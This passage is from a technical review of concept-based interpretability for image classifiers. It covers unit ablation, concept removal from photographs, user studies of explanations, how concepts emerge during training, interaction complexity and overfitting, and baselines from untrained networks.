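The pattern held across the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

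These results weaken Freiesleben's inference that removing all 37 airplane detectors would probably do little damage. In VGG-16, removing a group of units together did far more damage than removing any of them alone. However, Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance to a class rather than their match with a concept, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of removing the airplane detectors.

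Zeroing units, like any deletion test, may also mislead the network, but a different experiment supports the same conclusion. Bau and colleagues made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom by adding noise too faint for people to see. The noise lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 images attacked in this way, the units that changed most were those that the removal experiments had identified as important for the original and target classes.

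### Removing concepts from the photograph

Removing a unit that responds to snow shows that the unit matters to the network's prediction, but not that the snow in the image does, so later work removes the concept from the image. When Russo and colleagues erased named concepts from photographs, a ResNet-50's confidence in its original prediction fell by 47 percent for the average concept and by 94 percent for the concept in each image whose removal had the largest effect. Removing the three most influential concepts from each photograph lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 69 to 7 percent.

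Many of these large effects are unsurprising. For macaws, the influential concepts included "parrot", "tropical bird" and "macaw", and erasing any of these removes most of the bird. Removing "beak" or "eye" had a much smaller effect. This could mean that the network relies little on them, or just that they cover few pixels and the rest of the bird provides enough evidence.

Russo and colleagues also checked whether the editing itself had caused the drops. The edited photographs were very close to the originals on a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images. This makes obvious flaws unlikely, but because the measure compares whole collections, it could miss small traces around the filled gap that affect a classifier.

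### Whether concept explanations help people

An explanation can describe the network correctly and still not help the reader. A direct test is to show people explanations for some images, then ask them to predict the network's output for new images without explanations. *VisionLogic* reports a large study of this kind, with 465 participants recruited online. Participants received either no explanation, saliency maps (heat maps of important pixels), or concepts from one of three methods. The three tasks were detecting a bias in a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, finding a strategy for telling otters from beavers that isn't obvious to untrained people, and understanding a network's failures on two kinds of fox.

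Averaged over three sessions, participants predicted the network's output correctly this often:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Saliency maps | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| *VisionLogic* | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

The concepts from *VisionLogic* helped a great deal with huskies and wolves, where the improvement over every other group was statistically significant. For otters and beavers, they were significantly better than those from ACE and CRAFT. For the foxes, people who saw no explanation did best.

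ACE and CRAFT did about as well as saliency maps overall, so concepts as such were not clearly better than heat maps. Unlike ACE and CRAFT, *VisionLogic* blurs each candidate region and accepts it only if the feature switches off. Participants therefore saw image parts that the feature had been shown to depend on. But the methods differ in other ways, and the study didn't isolate the effect of this test. Saliency maps served as a control, so the results don't show how concepts compare with the best class attribution maps.

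The fox result matters most for anyone who hopes to use concepts to catch errors, because the fox task was the one about failures. The earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues is also a reason for caution, since people guessed barely better with concepts than with example images.

Participants in other recent studies answered easier questions. In a study for *ConEx*, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept in a photograph and chose the best match from five candidates. They also used one or two words to describe each concept they recognised, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked people to judge how interpretable concepts were, with and without a map of the pixels responsible. They received 38 complete responses across ten sets of questions, so only about four per set. Russo and colleagues had 30 people rate written reports about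 what a classifier relies on. The average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5, but the researchers don't regard this as a formal user study.

All three measure whether an explanation is clear or convincing. People could agree that a concept shows snow, describe it in the same words and still be wrong about what the network will do with the next photograph.

### Patterns without names and names without patterns

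Some patterns matter to a network but are hard to name. Bau and colleagues found that in VGG-16, units important for many classes matched named concepts better than units important for only one class or none. A unit that helps with a single class may combine several cues that are useful together only for that class. It may also detect something people have no word for, such as the predictive textures that Freiesleben discusses.

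Reuse causes a different problem, because a feature that serves many classes can be hard to name. *VisionLogic* found a feature in ConvNeXt that was needed in at least 1 percent of the photographs in each of 534 classes. One feature in a ResNet responded to both fox ears and church tops. Both are triangular, so "triangle" might be the right name, but only if the feature also responds to other triangles. Otherwise "fox ears or church tops" is more accurate, though it doesn't sound like a single concept.

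People can also misread a pattern because they judge it by where it is active, as with the "Elsewhere" atoms in DINOv2. Fel and colleagues suggest why such atoms might help a network. The DINOv2 classifier uses the average of the patch tokens as well as the class token, so evidence for a rabbit can count even if it is stored in the patches around the rabbit. That could be useful when part of the animal is hidden.

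Giving each concept a name in advance avoids some of this guesswork. Akash and colleagues found that the leading concept from FACE highlighted different parts of an electric guitar in different photographs, so no single name fitted it. Their own method's "maple neck" concept highlighted the neck every time. The names also influence which directions the method finds. When the researchers let the method learn the concept strengths freely, predictions from the rebuilt activations were just as accurate, but the deletion score fell sharply.

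A consistent map and a good deletion score don't show that a concept's name is right. Deleting the "maple neck" direction would lower the score for "electric guitar" by the same amount if the direction were called "long thin object" or "strings". The map shows that the concept is on the neck, but not that the wood matters. To test whether it does, researchers could edit the photographs to change only the neck's material, to rosewood or metal. If the concept stayed equally active, "neck" would be the better name.

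## How concepts form during training

The tests described so far examine a finished network. To follow a network while it trains, researchers usually plot its loss, which measures the error on the training images, and its accuracy on other images. These curves show how well the network performs but not what it has learned, and networks with almost the same accuracy can learn different concepts. Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet to classify scenes, and the standard version reached an accuracy of 50.0 percent. A version with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, reached 50.5 percent but had considerably fewer units that matched named concepts. A version without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, reached 49.2 percent and had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version.

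Concepts may also help show whether a failing training run can recover. In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained networks with weight changes that were too large and measured how varied the units' concepts were. In a VGG16, this diversity score fell from 1.89 to −1.80 within ten epochs (passes through the training images). Almost all units in the last convolutional layer then responded mainly to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs didn't restore the lost concepts. In InceptionV3, another convolutional network, accuracy also dropped sharply, but diversity fell only to 1.32 and both later recovered.

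Park and colleagues suggest stopping a run when the loss of diversity is severe, but their figures give no clear threshold. They count a ConvNeXt among the runs unlikely to recover, although its diversity had fallen only to 1.52. The InceptionV3 recovered even though its diversity had fallen further.

### Matching concepts between saved copies

To track concepts, researchers save copies of a network at intervals during training, find the concepts in each copy and match them between copies. They can match single units by number, but a unit's label can change even when its activations hardly do. If a unit's activations match "road" with a score of 0.050 and "car" with a score of 0.049, a tiny shift in them can change its label from "road" to "car".

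Directions are harder to match, because the whole activation space can change during training. Suppose that in a layer with two units, the direction for "wheel" is (1, 0) after 10 epochs and (0, 1) after 20, and that the next layer has adjusted its weights accordingly. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0, even though the concept may have exactly the same strength in every photograph as before.

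Dictionary atoms can also appear to change because training a dictionary twice on the same activations can give different atoms. Fel and colleagues found an average agreement of only 0.54 between two ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same DINOv2 activations. An agreement of 0.50 between dictionaries from two saved copies of a network would therefore be little evidence that the network had changed. To measure change, researchers first need to train several dictionaries on each copy, then count only the disagreement between copies that exceeds the disagreement among dictionaries from the same copy. Training one dictionary on both copies together removes the need for matching, but if the direction for "wheel" has moved, the dictionary may contain two wheel atoms, one of which seems to vanish as the other appears.

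Park and colleagues avoid comparing directions by comparing images instead. Their method has three steps:

1. For each unit in a fully trained network, they collect the ten images that activate it most. They then place the units on a map so that units with many images in common are close together.
2. They give each image a position on the same map, chosen so that the average position of a unit's ten images is close to the unit itself.
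3. They place a unit from any other copy or network at the average position of its own ten images.

If a unit responds most to the same wheels in two copies of the network from different epochs, the shared map gives it the same position for both, even if the axes have changed. Units related to cars stayed in one area of the shared map across epochs, whereas they flipped, rotated and shifted on maps from an older method that treats each copy separately.

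The researchers tested the matches with 260 people. Each task showed image patches for six units, five of which the method had grouped together, and participants selected the units that seemed to belong together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their choices agreed with the groups at 0.90 for units from one trained network and 0.86 for units from different networks and epochs, so people found the matches across networks and epochs almost as convincing as the groups within a single network. Because the map comes from a fully trained network, a pattern that exists only early in training has to be described by its resemblance to later concepts.

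### When concept detectors appear

Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to copies of the scene-classifying AlexNet saved during training. In the last convolutional layer, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Each step used 256 photographs, so the network had by then processed about 2.6 million photographs, slightly more than one pass through its training set. Some units settled on a concept much sooner. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* shows one that already detected snowy mountains after 2,446 steps. Two others first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes, which often appear on roads and runways.

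These units did not generally start as texture or material detectors and then become object detectors. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, however, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found in *Concept-Monitor* that units in the last stage responded to lines, patterns and textures after the first epoch, and none matched an object or a scene. Object and scene detectors appeared later. The units' concepts also spread out early in training and then mostly stayed the same. Two of the three units they followed closely kept their concepts for the last 30 of 40 epochs.

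The two studies used different methods to label units, but this probably doesn't explain their disagreement, because Khan and colleagues report consistent results when they use network dissection too. The studies also examined different networks at different stages. These two cases don't provide enough support for a general rule that networks learn textures before objects.

A new label for a unit doesn't show that the change matters to the network's output. To test this, Park and colleagues adapted TCAV to calculate the share of a class's photographs in which a unit's change between two epochs would raise the class score. In a VGG16, one unit changed from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change would raise the "bow tie" score in 92 percent of bow tie photographs. Other units important for this class came to respond to necks and faces. The researchers found that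 more than 70 percent of the photographs showed a person wearing the tie. An accuracy curve would show the improvement on bow ties but not that the network may partly be recognising people.

They then reversed such changes by giving units in the later copy the activations they had in the earlier one. Across 100 classes and three kinds of network, reversing the quarter of changes with the highest scores lowered accuracy most. Reversing the quarter with the lowest scores sometimes raised it. This is good evidence that the scores identify changes the network uses, but some of the drop in accuracy may have another cause, because the layers after these units received a mixture of old and new activations that neither copy would produce.

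### What the training task changes

Networks with the same design can learn very different concepts when they are trained on different tasks, as Bau and colleagues found by comparing AlexNets. Training on 365 kinds of scenes produced the most kinds of detectors. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by following objects through a video, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to match images with sounds developed some detectors for objects and parts, perhaps because people and cars have typical sounds.

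The random starting weights had much less influence. Three AlexNets trained the same way from different starting weights developed similar numbers of detectors. In the longer follow-up, a ResNet-18 trained to caption photographs developed many object detectors without being given a list of objects.

In the follow-up, the researchers also took a network trained on ImageNet's objects and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concepts. A detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and was labelled "white" and "crystalline" in between. Two other dog detectors began responding to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. For the 117 units that changed, the researchers judged that the old and new concepts were similar in shape in 47 cases, texture in 31, colour in 18 and type of object in 13. They saw no clear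 similarity in the other 8.

These figures suggest that training often adapts an existing detector to a new use. The network also learned the new task faster than one starting from random weights, and reached almost the same accuracy. But there is no comparison with further training on the original task, during which some units might also have changed labels.

### From simple to complex interactions

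Quanshi Zhang's group follows training by tracking Harsanyi interactions instead of units. It calls an interaction complex if it is of high order, meaning that it needs many image parts to be visible together. This differs from the everyday sense of complexity. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* points out that a large ball is no harder for a person to recognise than a small one, but it covers more parts of the image and can therefore involve an interaction of higher order.

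Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, trained LeNet, AlexNet and VGG networks on four image datasets, along with networks for text and three-dimensional shapes. Each training run lasted 512 epochs. For the images, the researchers divided an early feature map into a grid of patches, chose ten at random from the central area and calculated the interactions between them in saved copies of the network. They found the same sequence in all the networks:

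- Before training, most of the interaction strength was in sets of medium size.
- In the first phase, medium and complex interactions faded, while simple ones grew stronger. By the end of this phase, the networks had almost only simple interactions.
- In the second phase, the networks gradually learned more and more complex interactions.

Before training, interactions among a medium number of parts are strongest in total, mostly because there are more of them. Ten parts can form 10 sets of one part, 252 sets of five and one set of ten. If every interaction is random noise of about the same strength, the total strength must be greatest for sets of five. If the network's outputs contain independent errors instead, the noise in each interaction grows with the size of the set, and the peak moves to sets of six. Either way, strong medium interactions in an untrained network are not evidence of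 any concepts.

### The link with overfitting

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't help with new ones. A common sign is a growing gap between its loss on training images and its loss on test images. Zhang and colleagues found that this gap stayed small in the first phase and widened soon after the second began. The timing matches partly by definition, because they set the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the gap began to increase. But they also found that most of the networks had only the simplest interactions just before that point, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

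Accuracy on test images continued to rise after the second phase began, so the networks were learning useful features and overfitted ones at the same time. The start of this phase therefore does not mark when training becomes harmful.

More direct evidence comes from comparing interactions in training and test images. For each class, the researchers averaged every interaction's effect over the training images and over the test images, then measured the overlap. For non-negative averages $a_i$ and $b_i$, the overlap is

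$$\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

For example, if two interactions have average effects of 2 and 1 in training images but 1 and 1 in test images, the overlap is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. In four networks trained on different image datasets, the overlap fell steadily as the interactions became more complex.

The interaction formula may cause part of this fall, because it amplifies small differences between images more for complex interactions, even in a network that hasn't overfitted. Comparing two random halves of the training images would show how large this effect is.

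Experiments with wrong labels avoid some of this difficulty. A network can't predict a wrong label from the features that normally identify the photograph's class, so it has to memorise something peculiar to that photograph. Zhang and colleagues gave 0.17 percent of the training images wrong labels, and the networks used much more complex interactions for these images than for the others. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* mislabelled 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the images. With more wrong labels, the complex interactions became stronger and the networks learned simple ones more slowly.

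Complex interactions are also harder to learn. The same paper describes an artificial task in which a small network was trained on all 1,024 combinations of ten inputs to output 1 only when every input in a certain set was present. The network learned the interaction directly when the set was small, but when the set was large, it first learned a mixture of simpler interactions and only later removed them. A likely reason is that the network gets few examples of a large set's effect. A set of two inputs is fully present in 256 of the combinations, but a set of eight is fully present in only 4.

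These results show that memorising wrong labels produces complex interactions, but not that complex interactions cause poor performance on new images. To test whether they do, researchers could suppress complex interactions during training and see whether accuracy on test images improves.

### What the mathematical account assumes

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, offer a mathematical explanation of the second phase. They treat training as the gradual removal of noise from the network's weights, and calculate which interactions would fit the finished network's outputs best at each level of noise. If the finished network has only one interaction, with order $k$ and effect $I^*$, their solution simplifies to

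$$\hat I = \frac{I^*}{1+4^k\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the level of noise. The factor $4^k$ combines two disadvantages of complex interactions. Their noise is $2^k$ times as large, and they are active in only one of every $2^k$ masked images, so they contribute less to a good fit. The table shows how much of the final effect the network would have at two levels of noise:

| Parts in the interaction | Early, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Later, $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ |
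|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 13% |

Simple interactions therefore appear first, and more complex ones follow as the noise falls. Ren and colleagues compared the full version of this calculation with AlexNet and VGG networks on four image datasets, and with networks for text and three-dimensional shapes. The calculated mix of simple and complex interactions closely matched the networks' actual mix throughout the second phase.

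The match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be, because the researchers took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the noise level for each epoch that gave the best fit. They also assumed that noise falls during training, without deriving this from the training procedure. The account explains why simple interactions would come first under that assumption, but it can't predict which interactions a network will learn or when it will start to overfit.

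### The 2025 follow-up

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that interactions that carry over to new images become steadily weaker as their order, or complexity, rises, while those that don't are strongest at medium orders, as in an untrained network. If complexity alone kept interactions from carrying over, the most complex ones should instead dominate in an overfitted network.

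The researchers first compared saved copies of VGG and AlexNet networks and of a language model. Just before overfitting began, interactions were weaker at higher orders. The interactions that appeared during overfitting were strongest at medium orders. In separate experiments, the researchers added random noise to the weights of trained networks and made small misleading changes to the images. In both cases, the new interactions were again strongest at medium orders, and they grew stronger as the disturbance increased.

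Random noise in the weights should produce this shape, because random interactions also have it before training. The changes to images are a more doubtful test, because Cheng and colleagues assume that they introduce features that don't generalise, whereas Ilyas and colleagues argue that they exploit patterns that do.

Cheng and colleagues also separate the two kinds of interaction in a network by fitting two curves to the overall distribution of its interactions, one declining and one with a peak in the middle. When they added more noise, the peaked part grew and the declining part hardly changed. This could help estimate how much of a network's behaviour resembles noise. They acknowledge that it describes only a general trend and can't show whether a particular interaction will carry over to new images. For example, the order of an interaction between a tyre and a wheel arch isn't enough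 to show whether the interaction is useful or accidental.

Park and colleagues made a VGG16 overfit by removing dropout. It reached 99 percent accuracy on training images but only 37 percent on test images. As its training accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 percent, its units moved 39 percent less on the concept map than those of a normal VGG16. The network may have been memorising images without forming new concepts. But in an overfitted ConvNeXt the difference over the same accuracy range was only about 5 percent, so slower concept change isn't yet a dependable sign of overfitting.

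### Comparison with untrained networks

A pattern found in a trained network may have existed before training. For example, a random filter with the weights (0.9, −0.2, −0.7) outputs 0 over three equally bright pixels with the value 1. If the third pixel is dark, with the value 0, the filter outputs 0.7, so it responds to an edge without any training. Photographs also have regularities, such as dark wheels against pale roads, so combinations of random filters could separate many photographs with wheels from those without.

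*Position* cites plausible interpretations of untrained networks, produced with sparse autoencoders and heat maps. Such results are a serious problem for claims about learning, because a concept should count as learned only if it is absent or clearly weaker in a copy of the network with random weights. Suppose a probe for "wheel" is right 70 percent of the time on an untrained network and 90 percent on the trained one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Training then accounts for 20 of the 40 points above chance.

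Rocchi and colleagues tested random dictionaries and found that training the dictionary can add little on some measures. The random and trained dictionaries were both applied to activations from a trained network, so the comparison doesn't show what training the network added. To measure that, researchers have to apply the same method to activations from an untrained network.

McGrath and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. In the passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, they report that they probed for a broad range of human chess concepts and showed when and where the network represented them. Repeating the same probe throughout training shows when each concept appears, which a curve of playing strength can't show.

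Some chess concepts need a stricter comparison than others, because a probe could detect them without any help from training. For example, the network receives the position of every piece as input, so a probe could work out which side has more material by adding up the values of the pieces. If a probe for a harder concept, such as king safety, succeeds only on copies of the network saved later in training, that is better evidence of learning. Even then, the probe shows only that the information has become easy to read, and the network may not use it to choose moves.

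Conversely, a network can learn to use a pattern that training did not create. An edge filter may keep its random weights while later layers learn to use it to recognise wheels. By Freiesleben's two conditions, the filter's response to edges was present from the start, but its role in the prediction is learned. Comparing the filter's activations before and after training would miss this change. Removing the filter from each copy of the network saved during training and measuring how much its predictions worsen would show when the network began to depend on the filter.
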